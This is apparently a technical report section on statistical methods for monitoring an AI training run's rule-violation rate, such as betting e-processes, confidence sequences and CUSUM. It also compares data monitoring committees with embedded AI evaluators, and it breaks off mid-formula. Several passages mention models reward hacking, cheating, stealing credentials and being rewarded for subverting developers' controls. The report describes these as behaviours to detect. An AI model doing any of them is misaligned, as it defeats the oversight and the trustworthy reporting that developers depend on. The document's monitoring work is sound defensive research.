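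The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025) gives recommendations for how a committee should work. Its members should be independent of the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial. They see all the accumulating data by treatment group, which the people running the trial normally do not. They can call unscheduled meetings and request new analyses without telling the sponsor. Before the first patient enrols, the committee and the sponsor agree on a charter that defines the committee's role and states whether its statistical rules are binding.

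CTTI says the statistical plan in the charter "serves as a guide". A boundary covers one outcome, but the committee has to weigh benefits against harms, look at other outcomes and judge whether the data are sound. A cluster of reactions at one hospital may turn out to be a recording error. A few deaths from an unexpected cause may justify stopping a trial even if it has crossed no boundary.

This freedom lowers the probability of stopping a safe trial when the committee looks into a crossing and continues, but raises it, possibly above $\alpha$, when the committee stops a trial that has crossed no boundary. Judgment also lets people explain away real alarms, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they wrongly dismissed flagged environments. The committee only advises, and the sponsor makes the final decision. As a safeguard, CTTI recommends that if the sponsor overrides the committee, it should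 send regulators and ethics boards the committee's recommendation and its own reasons in writing.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, AI developers began to admit outside evaluators, who are the industry's closest equivalent to a monitoring committee. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who could observe models during training. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) extended such access to METR and set conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

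Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for admitting external evaluators during training, because tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. One of the OpenAI projects comes close to what a trial committee does. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to checkpoints, training episodes and the records of OpenAI's own monitors, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR could then recompute a violation rate from the episodes.

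The other projects have different aims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz considers this closer to contract work than independent assessment.

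The evaluators have less access than a trial committee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Anthropic also says there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Trial committees have had decades to settle these questions, while the evaluators' first projects are only weeks or months old.

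Publication has also been contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large assessment under the new terms, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that this evidence had been redacted, and Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right at OpenAI. A trial committee also keeps interim data confidential, but regulators can see its minutes and reports when the trial ends.

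A developer could adopt the most useful part of the trial system, a charter written before the run starts, without settling any of these disputes. The charter would state the limit, the detector, the planned number of episodes, the spending function and who receives an alarm. An embedded evaluator could then check whether the developer followed it, even if the violation counts remained secret.

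## Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Unlike alpha spending, testing by betting stays valid even if the run has no planned length and the results affect when the developer looks. The developer bets imaginary money against the claim that the violation rate is within the limit. If the claim is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so large winnings are unlikely and count as evidence against it.

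### Betting against the limit

The developer starts with wealth $W_0 = 1$ and updates it after each step:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + c_t\,(x_t - p_0)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the share of violations at step $t$, $p_0$ is the limit, and $c_t$ is the stake. The developer chooses the stake before step $t$ and may use all earlier data. The stake must lie between 0 and $1/p_0$ so that wealth cannot become negative even if a step has no violations. The developer raises an alarm when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops this game for any measurement between 0 and 1.

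In the running example, the limit is 1% and each step has 200 screened episodes. With a constant stake of 10, a step without violations reduces the current wealth by 10%. Two violations leave it unchanged, and each violation beyond two adds 5%. If $\alpha$ is 2.5%, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 40. At six violations per step, that would take 21 consecutive steps.

### Ville's inequality

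Suppose that, given everything that happened before step $t$, the expected share of violations at that step is at most $p_0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[W_t \mid \text{past}] = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + c_t\,(\mathbb{E}[x_t \mid \text{past}] - p_0)\big) \le W_{t-1}$$

so wealth does not grow on average, whatever stakes the developer chooses. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville derived from this a bound on the chance of ever becoming rich. The proof is short. Let the developer stop betting as soon as wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, and look at the wealth after any number of steps $N$. Its expected value is still at most 1, because setting the stake to zero keeps wealth constant. In the runs that reached $1/\alpha$, wealth is at least $1/\alpha$, and in all the others it is at least zero. Therefore

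$$1 \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\text{wealth at } N] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\, P(\text{wealth reached } 1/\alpha \text{ by step } N)$$

and the probability on the right is at most $\alpha$. Since this holds for every $N$, it also holds for a run of unlimited length.

The wealth and the likelihood ratio in Wald's sequential test are both e-processes. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever one stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results. A developer who uses one can check the results after every step, check more often after a bad day, or extend the run from 1,000 steps to 1,500 without recalculating anything. The developer can also keep betting after an alarm, and if the wealth reached 400, that would be evidence at the 0.25% level.

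### What the null hypothesis means for a changing policy

There are two ways to state that a run is within its limit. One is that the expected rate was within the limit at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_s \mid \text{past}] \le p_0 \quad \text{for every step } s \le t$$

The other is that the average of the expected rates so far is within the limit:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}[x_s \mid \text{past}] \le p_0$$

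Correlation between steps does not invalidate the betting game, because the game tests the every-step hypothesis. The episodes at step 400 influence the policy at step 401, so neighbouring counts resemble each other. But that influence has already occurred when step 401 begins, and the expected rate for the step includes it. If this rate is within the limit, the bet at step 401 is fair or unfavourable regardless of what came before. The developer does not have to estimate the autocorrelation, which a cumulative z-score would require.

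The same reasoning works outside training. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's surroundings behave as a mathematical model predicts. Given the events so far, the model allows a range of probabilities for the next event. The true probabilities may change with each new event, but as long as they stay within the range, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run stays below $\alpha$. In 925 monitoring tasks across 23 environments, the new monitors generally detected mismatches faster than earlier ones. They also missed fewer when the bets could depend on features of the situation, such as the agent's position. A developer could similarly raise the stake for training steps with many tasks of a tempting type.

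The every-step hypothesis is strict. Suppose the true rate varies slowly around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, as in the earlier example of a correlated series. About half of the policies would slightly exceed the limit, and a constant stake of 10 would raise an alarm in roughly 30% of such runs within 600 steps. These alarms are correct, because the limit applies to every step. A developer willing to tolerate such variation should set the limit further above the usual rate.

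### One bet per step

The condition behind Ville's inequality can fail if the developer bets after every episode instead of every step. In the earlier example, one task in 30 tempts the model, and the model breaks the rule in 30% of its attempts at such a task, so the overall rate is exactly 1%. But if the first of ten attempts at a task is a violation, the developer knows that the task is a tempting one and that the next attempt also has a 30% chance of being a violation. The expected rate given the past is then far above the limit, even though the policy's overall rate is within it.

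Suppose the developer bets on a rate of 2% against 1%, so that each violation doubles wealth and each clean episode reduces it by 1%. Expected wealth after one step is 1 if episodes are independent with a violation rate of 1%, but about 216 under the clustered pattern. Under that pattern, the chance of reaching 40 in the first step is about 3%, which already exceeds the 2.5% meant to cover the whole run.

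Betting on a single average of the 200 episodes, $x_t$, avoids this problem. The expected value of an average does not depend on how its parts are correlated, so the bet stays fair however strongly violations clump. Clumping still slows the test down. With a constant stake of 10 from step 1, the alarm comes about 56 steps after the rate doubles if episodes are independent, and about 105 steps after it doubles under the clustered pattern, if the doubling means that tempting tasks become twice as common. The O'Brien-Fleming rule, checked at every step, took about 50 and 95 steps respectively, but unlike the betting test, it required the clustering factor and the planned length of the run.

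A developer who screens only one attempt at each of 200 freshly drawn tasks can bet on each episode separately, because the result on one task doesn't help predict the result on the next.

### Confidence sequences

A developer may want a range of plausible violation rates as well as an alarm. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with a probability of 95% at any one look chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a probability of 95%, all contain the true value at the same time. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the difference lies in where the phrase "for all times" stands in the definition:

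$$\text{interval: for all } t,\ \ P(\mu \in C_t) \ge 0.95 \qquad\qquad \text{sequence: } P(\text{for all } t,\ \mu \in C_t) \ge 0.95$$

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct a confidence sequence by playing a betting game for each candidate value $m$, in which they bet against the claim that the true rate is $m$. At any time, the interval consists of the candidates whose game has not yet reached a wealth of $1/\alpha$. It excludes the true rate only if that rate's own game reaches $1/\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

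This construction assumes that the expected rate, given the past, is the same at every step. It therefore suits a frozen checkpoint better than a training run. For a rate that moves, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give intervals for the average of the expected rates so far. They work with the difference between each observation and its own expected value. These differences are pure noise, so a bound on their sum holds whatever path the expected rates take. One version, for observations between 0 and 1, has a closed formula:

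$$\bar{x}_n \pm \frac{1.7\sqrt{V_n\,(\log\log 2V_n + 3.8)} + 3.4\log\log 2V_n + 13}{n}$$

Here $\bar{x}_n$ is the average of $n$ observations. $V_n$ is the sum of the squared differences between each observation and the average of those before it, or 1 if that sum is less than 1.

With independent episodes, the interval at step 600 of the running example is 1% plus or minus 0.13 percentage points. Its lower end rises above 1% about 92 steps after the rate doubles. A confidence sequence that used only the observations' range, 0 to 1, and ignored their low variance would have a margin of about 1.07 points at step 600. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared the two approaches in experiments that test explanations of how neural networks work. Betting sequences, which adapt to the observed variance, needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than sequences that use only the range.

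The closed formula is of little use if each step enters as one average, because $n$ is then 600 instead of 120,000 and the constant 13 alone adds 2.2 percentage points to the margin. The betting test avoids this problem because its stake size depends on how far wealth can fall in a step without violations.

Intervals that stay valid at all times are wider than ordinary ones. Howard and colleagues report that good confidence sequences stay less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals over sample sizes that differ by a factor of 100,000. A developer can choose the sample size at which the margin, measured in standard errors, is smallest. At the 5% level, that smallest margin is about 3.0 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single look. At a hundred times the chosen sample size, the margin is only 3.6, so a poor guess about the length of the run makes the intervals only a little wider.

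Neither kind of sequence gives the current policy's violation rate. Bongers, at the Dutch research institute CWI, is developing confidence sequences that evaluate one policy using data collected under another. A developer could use such a method to estimate the current policy's rate by reweighting episodes from recent policies. However, Bongers notes that the overlap between the episodes two policies produce can shrink exponentially as episodes get longer, and a long agent task may involve hundreds of actions.

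### When the every-step and average hypotheses disagree

In the earlier example, where the violation rate is 0.2% for 600 steps and 2% for the remaining 400, the average so far never rises above 0.92%, so a confidence sequence for the average should not, and normally does not, exclude 1%. The every-step hypothesis, however, is false from step 601 onward, and a well-designed bet can reject it within a few dozen steps of the change.

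The opposite disagreement arises when a run starts badly and improves. In the earlier example, where the violation rate was 5% for 200 steps and 0.5% for the next 800, a confidence sequence correctly places the average above the limit, although the final policy is within the limit. The betting test would also have raised an alarm early in the run, and that alarm remains correct about those early steps.

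If the average exceeds the limit, at least one step must have exceeded it, so evidence against the average hypothesis is also evidence against the every-step hypothesis. The reverse does not hold. A developer whose limit applies to each policy should test the every-step hypothesis. If each violation causes separate harm and the limit is a budget for the total, the developer should test the average hypothesis.

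### A bet that starts too early

A valid test can still be nearly useless. With independent episodes, the logarithm of wealth in the bet on 2% against 1% is the same as the score in Wald's test, which stands at about −374 when the rate doubles in the running example. From then on it grows on average by

$$0.02\,\log 2 + 0.98\,\log\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 0.0039$$

per episode, so reaching the alarm level of $\log 40 = 3.69$ takes about 480 steps. The run has 400 left, and only about one run in 25 raises an alarm after the change.

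This problem is worse when the model behaves well at first. If the early violation rate is 0.2% instead of 1%, even the cautious constant stake of 10 loses about 50 log units before the breach begins at step 601 and regains only 37 by the end of the run.

### Smaller bets, adaptive bets and fresh starts

The next table compares several remedies. It assumes independent episodes, a threshold of 40 and a rate that doubles from 1% to 2% after step 600. The delays are approximate, and chance can make them shorter or longer.

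| Bet | Expected log wealth at step 600 | Steps from the change to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% against 1%, from step 1 | −374 | 480, after the run has ended |
| 1.2% against 1%, from step 1 | −21 | 76 |
| 1.1% against 1%, from step 1 | −6 | 51 |
| Adaptive, using the rate over the whole run so far | −0.6 | 55 |
| Adaptive, using the rate over the last 50 steps | −3 | 21 |
| 2% against 1%, spread over 1,000 starting steps | above −1 | 14 |
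| 2% against 1%, from step 601 | 0 | 5 |

Betting on a smaller excess reduces the losses before the change much more than it reduces the gains afterward. A bet on 1.1% gains slowly after the change, but it has lost so little by then that it reaches the threshold long before a bet on 1.2%.

An adaptive bet replaces the fixed alternative with an estimate from earlier data. If the estimate is at or below the limit, the developer bets nothing. The test stays valid because the developer chooses each stake before seeing the data it applies to. The calculation for the whole-run version assumes a starting guess of 1%, weighted as if it came from 20 steps of data. An estimate from the last 50 steps is noisier, so the developer loses more while nothing is wrong, but the bet responds sooner when the rate rises.

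The two versions differ most when the violation rate rises from 0.2% to 2%. The whole-run average stays below 1% throughout the run, so a bettor who relies on it never bets and never raises an alarm. A bettor who relies on the average of the last 50 steps raises an alarm about 34 steps after the change.

A developer can also divide the initial wealth among accounts that start at different times. In a run of 1,000 steps, one account of 0.001 can start at each step. The accounts still total 1 at the beginning, so Ville's inequality applies to their sum. The account that starts at step 601 loses nothing during the earlier steps, but it has to grow 40,000-fold instead of 40-fold to reach 40, which takes about 14 steps instead of five. The delay is the same if the early rate is 0.2%. If that account alone reaches 40, the developer knows that at least one step after step 600 exceeded the limit.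 Statisticians have developed this idea into e-detectors, which detect changes in a stream with no planned end.

Restarting the whole bet is a coarser remedy. A developer might restart whenever new training environments arrive, as long as each start has its own share of $\alpha$. If the $j$-th start gets a share of $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$, the shares never add up to more than one, however many starts there are. The first start gets 61% of $\alpha$ and the second 15%.

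### Auditing and evaluating a fixed model

In 2026, researchers applied e-processes to AI systems in several ways, mostly to models that do not change. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies an auditor who chooses each test case based on earlier results. The null hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum score on every group containing at least 5% of inputs. The auditor bets against whichever group currently looks weakest.

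The model in these audits is fixed, but the expected score changes from one observation to the next as the auditor moves towards weak spots, so the statistics resemble those of a training run. Zhou and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive bets, each with one starting time or with wealth spread over many. In 100 simulated audits per setting, on science questions with an artificial weakness in chemistry, the adaptive bet with many starting times found the weakness most often. Spreading the wealth made little difference with fixed bets because, Zhou and colleagues explain, every fixed bet assumes the same failure rate wherever it starts. In the running example, however, spreading helps even a fixed bet, because an account opened at step 1 loses money for 120,000 episodes before the change.

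A second experiment used a language-model system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The data covered 81 notes and 28 categories, for a total of 2,268 comparisons with human annotations. The required minimum agreement was 83%. The system agreed with the humans 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive bet with many starting times again had the most power among the methods that were not given the weak categories in advance.

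Zhou and colleagues also prove a limit on confirming safety early. A test can reject the claim that all is well as soon as there is enough evidence. But if the claim is that a failure will emerge within a given number of observations, no valid test can reject it early with more power than its false alarm rate. Likewise, data from a training run up to step 600 cannot rule out a breach at step 601.

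*CELEUS* (2026) reduces the number of labels needed to estimate a fixed model's error rate on a fixed pool of questions. It stops labeling when the confidence interval is narrow enough. A smaller model predicts errors on the unchecked questions, and the method is more likely to select questions where those predictions are least certain. A correction for the unequal selection probabilities keeps the estimate unbiased. To reach an interval 0.05 wide on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, *CELEUS* needed 3,242 labels, compared with 8,144 for a standard betting method. Across three benchmarks, it needed 54% to 62% fewer labels.

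In a synthetic test in the same paper, an earlier method that adapted to its own data without a valid sequence produced a final interval that missed the true value 16.1% of the time, when the error rate should have been at most 5%. *CELEUS* missed it 2.1% of the time. A developer could use a method like *CELEUS* to measure a saved checkpoint at lower cost. It would not work on a policy that is still changing, because it assumes that the result for each question stays the same throughout the evaluation.

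### Risk control while the model learns

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) comes closest to monitoring a training run. It considers a model that an organisation, such as a hospital, runs in-house and keeps training on its own data, with a program that checks each answer. The organisation can release or withhold each answer, but no more than a set share of the released answers may fail the check. The method scores the model's confidence in each answer and runs a separate e-process for each of 15 candidate confidence cut-offs. It releases answers using the most permissive cut-off that has passed its test.

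Here the bets are in the opposite direction: the null hypothesis is that a cut-off is unsafe, and wealth grows when the released answers contain fewer failures than the budget allows. The stake depends on the running average of past results. The method divides the stream into epochs, starts new bets in each one, and gives each new epoch a smaller share of the error probability.

The main experiment covered five combinations of model and benchmark, with 10,300 rounds in total and model updates between rounds. Khosravi and Huo replayed each stream 20 times. The failure rate among released answers did not exceed the budget in any of the 100 replays, and the method released at least half of the answers in every combination. Methods that calibrate a cut-off once on earlier data also mostly stayed within the budget, but each released only 3% to 26% of the answers in at least one combination. Releasing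 every answer always led to a failure rate above the budget.

The result supports using e-processes to monitor a policy that changes between rounds, with some reservations. The replays extend the streams by reshuffling the same answers, so they are not 100 separate training runs. The budgets ranged from 15% to 40%, far above the rate of credential theft a developer would tolerate. The checking program was also correct by definition, whereas a language model that judges transcripts makes mistakes.

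Certifying safety also requires a stronger conclusion than raising an alarm. A developer can justify an alarm by rejecting the hypothesis that every step was within the limit, because this means at least one step exceeded it. But a hospital that rejects the hypothesis that a cut-off was unsafe in every round has shown only that the cut-off was safe in at least one. To conclude that it is still safe, Khosravi and Huo have to assume that the model's behavior does not drift too far within an epoch. Training can violate that assumption, since a newly discovered way to cheat may become common within a few steps.

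### When a calibrated threshold does as well

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared ways to monitor single outputs while a language model was producing them, and found little benefit from sequential tests. After each part of an output, a second model scored how likely the whole output was to be correct or harmless. The simplest monitor raised an alarm when this score fell below a fixed threshold, which the researchers set on labelled examples to keep the probability of a false alarm on a good output below a chosen level.

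They compared this with two versions of a sequential test called e-valuator. The test estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are for a bad output than for a good one, and uses this ratio as an e-process. The data were two models' solutions to mathematics problems (one model was right 90% of the time, the other 26%) and two collections of conversations and answers, some of them harmful.

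Which approach had the most power depended on the dataset. One version of the sequential test detected the most harmful conversations in a collection of deliberate attacks, and the thresholds detected the most on the other harmful-content dataset. On mathematics, the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions but caught them later than the thresholds, which typically raised the alarm about halfway through a solution. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. A scoring model trained for the task gave a power close to 1 on one harmful-content dataset, while a general safety classifier stayed below 0.8 on the other.

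One sequential version also exceeded its target false alarm rate for the weaker mathematics model when the target was 5% or 10%. This is consistent with Ville's inequality, which holds for the true likelihood ratio, because e-valuator has to estimate that ratio from examples. An estimated ratio can grow on average even when the output is good. A bet on violation counts avoids this risk because its fairness depends only on the limit $p_0$, which is known.

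The comparison shows that on short sequences, a developer whose labelled examples match the new data may gain little from a more elaborate test. The examples continue to match if the model is fixed and its users are stable. Training, however, soon changes the policy that produced the examples, so a threshold calibrated at step 100 has no guarantee at step 600.

The two methods also test different things. Schirmer and colleagues control the probability of a false alarm for each output, so their monitor flags individual episodes. At a level of 5%, it would wrongly flag about ten of the 200 episodes in each step of the running example, where only two contain violations. Their experiments do not cover whether the violation rate has exceeded its limit at any point in 1,000 steps, which depends on the whole stream of flags. A developer could use a calibrated threshold to judge each episode and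 an e-process to judge the run.

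## Detecting when the violation rate changes

A developer may want to know when the violation rate rises, even if it stays within the limit. A change detector compares recent data with a baseline, which is the rate the developer expects if nothing has changed. The best-known change detector is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954.

### The cumulative sum

CUSUM uses the same score as Wald's sequential test, the logarithm of how much better a higher rate $p_1$ explains the data than the baseline $p_0$. In the running example, $p_0$ is 1% and $p_1$ is 2%. A step with $k$ violations among 200 episodes contributes

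$$\ell = k\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (200-k)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \approx 0.70\,k - 2.03$$

Two violations, the expected number at the baseline, lower the score by 0.62, and four raise it by 0.78. The developer adds each contribution to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $h$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h$$

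If the total starts at 0 and five steps bring 2, 1, 4, 6 and 3 violations, the totals after each step are 0, 0, 0.78, 2.97 and 3.05. A sixth step without violations lowers the total to 1.02.

The reset fixes the problem that made Wald's test useless for late changes. The score stays just above zero for 600 steps instead of falling far below it, so it can start climbing as soon as the rate doubles. The last reset before the alarm also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened, which the developer can use to choose a checkpoint to go back to.

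### Average run length and delay

CUSUM has no planned end, and if it runs long enough it will raise a false alarm even when the violation rate hasn't changed. Its error measure is therefore the average run length, the mean number of updates before a false alarm. By Gary Lorden's bound, an alarm threshold of $h = \log g$ gives an average run length of at least $g$ updates.

A betting argument shows why. Suppose the developer opens a new account holding 1 unit at every update and bets each account on $p_1$ against $p_0$. While the rate is at the baseline, no account grows on average, so the expected total when the developer stops equals the expected number of accounts opened. At the alarm, the largest account holds at least $e^h = g$, so the expected number of accounts, and therefore of updates, is at least $g$.

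After a change to $p_1$, the score grows on average by

$$I = p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

per episode, and the delay is roughly $h/I$. If the developer updates the score after every episode and tolerates one false alarm per million episodes (5,000 steps), $h$ is 13.8. With $I = 0.0039$, the delay is about 3,500 episodes, or 18 steps, if episodes are independent.

The bound counts updates, so the developer can shorten the delay by updating once per step. The same tolerance then corresponds to $g = 5{,}000$, which lowers $h$ to 8.5 and the delay to about 11 steps. This threshold is still cautious. A more exact calculation for independent episodes gives an average run length of 5,000 steps at a threshold of about 6.7, which reduces the delay to about nine steps.

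Lorden judged delay by the worst case, which is the average delay when the change comes at the least favorable time and after the least favorable data. For CUSUM, the worst case is a score of zero when the rate rises. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) recount in *E-detectors* that if the developer knows the violation rates before and after the change, no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

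An average run length of 5,000 steps allows up to a 20% chance of a false alarm during a run of 1,000 steps. To lower that limit to 2.5%, the developer needs $g = 40{,}000$ steps and $h = 10.6$, and waits about 14 steps to detect a change. The bet with its wealth spread over 1,000 starting steps is nearly the same procedure and had the same delay. How many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a late discovery.

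### When attempts at one task resemble each other

These delays assume independent episodes. Episodes are not independent in the earlier pattern, where one task in 30 tempts the model and it breaks the rule in 30% of its attempts at that task. Under that pattern, a CUSUM with $h = 8.5$ would raise a false alarm roughly every 85 steps instead of every 5,000 or more.

Dividing the score by the clustering factor of 3.7 restores the average run length almost exactly, but it also multiplies the detection delay by 3.7. The delay rises from 11 steps to about 40, or from 18 to about 65 with the per-episode threshold.

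Counting tasks instead of episodes recovers part of the loss. If the developer records only whether a task produced any violation, ten attempts become one observation, and the delay is about 33 steps when the violation rate doubles because tempting tasks become twice as common. But if the model starts cheating in 60% of its attempts on the same tasks, this count hardly changes, because nearly every tempting task already produced at least one violation. A careful developer would run both counts, each with its own share of the tolerated false alarms.

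### A smoothed curve with computed limits

The exponentially weighted control chart, which Roberts introduced in 1959, plots the same moving average that developers use for training curves. The difference is a line drawn at

$$p_0 + L\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-b}{1+b}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the violation share in one step, $b$ is the smoothing constant and $L$ sets the false alarm rate. With $b = 0.99$ and independent episodes, an $L$ of about 2.8 gives one false alarm per 5,000 steps and puts the line at 1.14%. The curve crosses it about 15 steps after the rate doubles. Someone who reads the same curve by eye and waits until it has risen halfway to 2% waits 69 steps.

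Reading by eye is also hard to repeat. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a language model that scored another model's answers, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. They then dated the onset of hacking from two smoothed curves, one for the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and one for how common the exploit was among high-scoring answers. To avoid relying on one threshold, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds. In a run where hacking arrived suddenly, the dates fell between steps 460 and 466. In another, where the model was slow to master the exploit, the same data gave dates from step 301 to step 443.

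The next table compares the chart with CUSUM and with the simplest rule, which raises an alarm when a single step has nine or more violations. All three are set to give about one false alarm per 5,000 steps when episodes are independent. The delays are approximate.

| Change from a rate of 1% | Nine or more in one step | Smoothed chart, $b = 0.99$ | CUSUM set for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting rise to 2% | 50 steps | 15 steps | 9 steps |
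| Lasting rise to 1.2% | 1,300 steps | 105 steps | 320 steps |
| Steady climb to 2% over 400 steps | 260 steps | 115 steps | 160 steps |
| A single step at 5% | alarm in two cases out of three | rarely an alarm | alarm in one case out of four |

CUSUM is fastest for the change it was set for and slow for smaller ones, because its score rises on average only when the rate is above 1.44%. The smoothed chart's long memory suits small or gradual changes. Only the raw count detects isolated bursts well. The settings matter more than the choice between CUSUM and the chart. With $b = 0.9$ and a line near 1.6%, the chart also detects the doubling in about nine steps, and a CUSUM set for 1.2% detects a rise to 1.2% in about 110 steps.

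### E-detectors

CUSUM as Page designed it needs a formula for the probability of the data before and after the change. Shin and colleagues remove that requirement. An e-detector is a running measure $M$ that is never negative and that satisfies, as long as no change has occurred,

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every rule $\tau$ for stopping. An alarm at $M \ge g$ then guarantees an average run length of at least $g$, by the argument about accounts given above for CUSUM.

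Any valid bet can supply the accounts. If $L_t$ is the factor by which the bet multiplies wealth at step $t$, there are two natural ways to combine accounts opened at different times:

$$M_t = L_t\,\max(M_{t-1},\,1) \qquad\text{or}\qquad M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1)$$

The left-hand version uses the largest account balance, as CUSUM does. The right-hand version, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, uses the sum of all the balances. The sum reaches the threshold $g$ no later than the maximum does, so Shin and colleagues recommend it when the developer can't calibrate a lower threshold for the maximum.

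For violation counts, the developer can use the bet on the average of each step, $L_t = 1 + c\,(x_t - p_0)$. With a stake $c$ of 50 and $g = 5{,}000$ steps, the alarm comes roughly 25 steps after the rate doubles if episodes are independent, and roughly 40 if they follow the clustered pattern. The delay for clustered data is about the same as corrected CUSUM's, without requiring an estimate of the clustering factor. If the size of the change is unknown, the developer can run several e-detectors with different stakes and average them, because the average is also an e-detector.

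Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the points difference in each game of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeds 80 points, and looked for a change from an average of at most −1 to an average above 1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. As with a training run, past data offered no trustworthy sample of normal behavior, because the team's form varied so much from season to season.

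If the accounts start with weights that add up to at most 1, the method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

The Cavaliers example still uses a baseline fixed in advance. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) also removes this requirement. Its method runs an e-detector against every candidate baseline and raises an alarm only when all the e-detectors have reached the threshold, so that no constant rate can explain the data. The change must come late enough for the earlier data to establish the baseline. If it comes at the first observation, the whole stream looks constant and no method can detect the change.

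A related rule starts a new confidence sequence at regular intervals and raises an alarm when the sequences no longer have any value in common. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applied it to models that predict which mortgage holders will repay early. The rule guarantees a mean of at least 20 months between false alarms. The guarantee is again loose, because only 6% to 7% of simulated 12-year histories with no change produced an alarm.

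### Correlation between steps

Ordinary control charts assume that the noise in successive measurements is independent. If the noise is positively autocorrelated, the smoothed curve wanders further than the computed limit allows for. Suppose a developer sets a chart with $b = 0.99$ for one false alarm per 5,000 steps, assuming independent noise, but the noise follows a first-order autoregressive process. A false alarm then comes about every 1,350 steps if the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.25, about every 540 if it is 0.5, and about every 230 if it is 0.75.

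A residual chart is meant to remove the correlation before testing. The developer fits a model that predicts each measurement from earlier ones and charts the prediction errors, which are independent if the model is right. This restores the false alarm rate but hides part of the change. When the level shifts by $\delta$ and the correlation is $r$, the first error shifts by the full $\delta$, but later errors shift by only $(1-r)\,\delta$ because the predictions now partly reflect the new level. Even after accounting for the errors' smaller noise, the information per step falls by a factor of $(1+r)/(1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$ the delay triples, which matches the result from the effective sample size.

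In a training run, the fitted model can prevent the chart from detecting a rising violation rate, not just delay detection. If the rate climbed during the steps used for fitting, the climb looks like strong autocorrelation. The model then predicts further increases, so its errors stay small while the rate keeps rising.

An e-detector for the limit needs neither correction, because its bets remain valid when steps are correlated. Shin and colleagues also allow each measurement before the change to have its own distribution. But this protection applies only to a rate that stays below a fixed number. If the rate varies around its own average, the developer needs to know how it normally varies, and can learn this most directly by resampling recorded data.

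### Greenberg and Mannor's test for a trained agent

Greenberg and Mannor built such a procedure for agents in simulated control tasks. It detects falling rewards instead of rising violations, but the problem has the same form. Within an episode, the rewards are strongly correlated and much noisier at some times than at others. The procedure combines a better statistic with a way to set its threshold.

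The statistic weights each moment by how informative it is. Let $X$ be the sequence of rewards and $\Sigma$ the matrix of their variances and covariances, estimated from recorded episodes. The test computes

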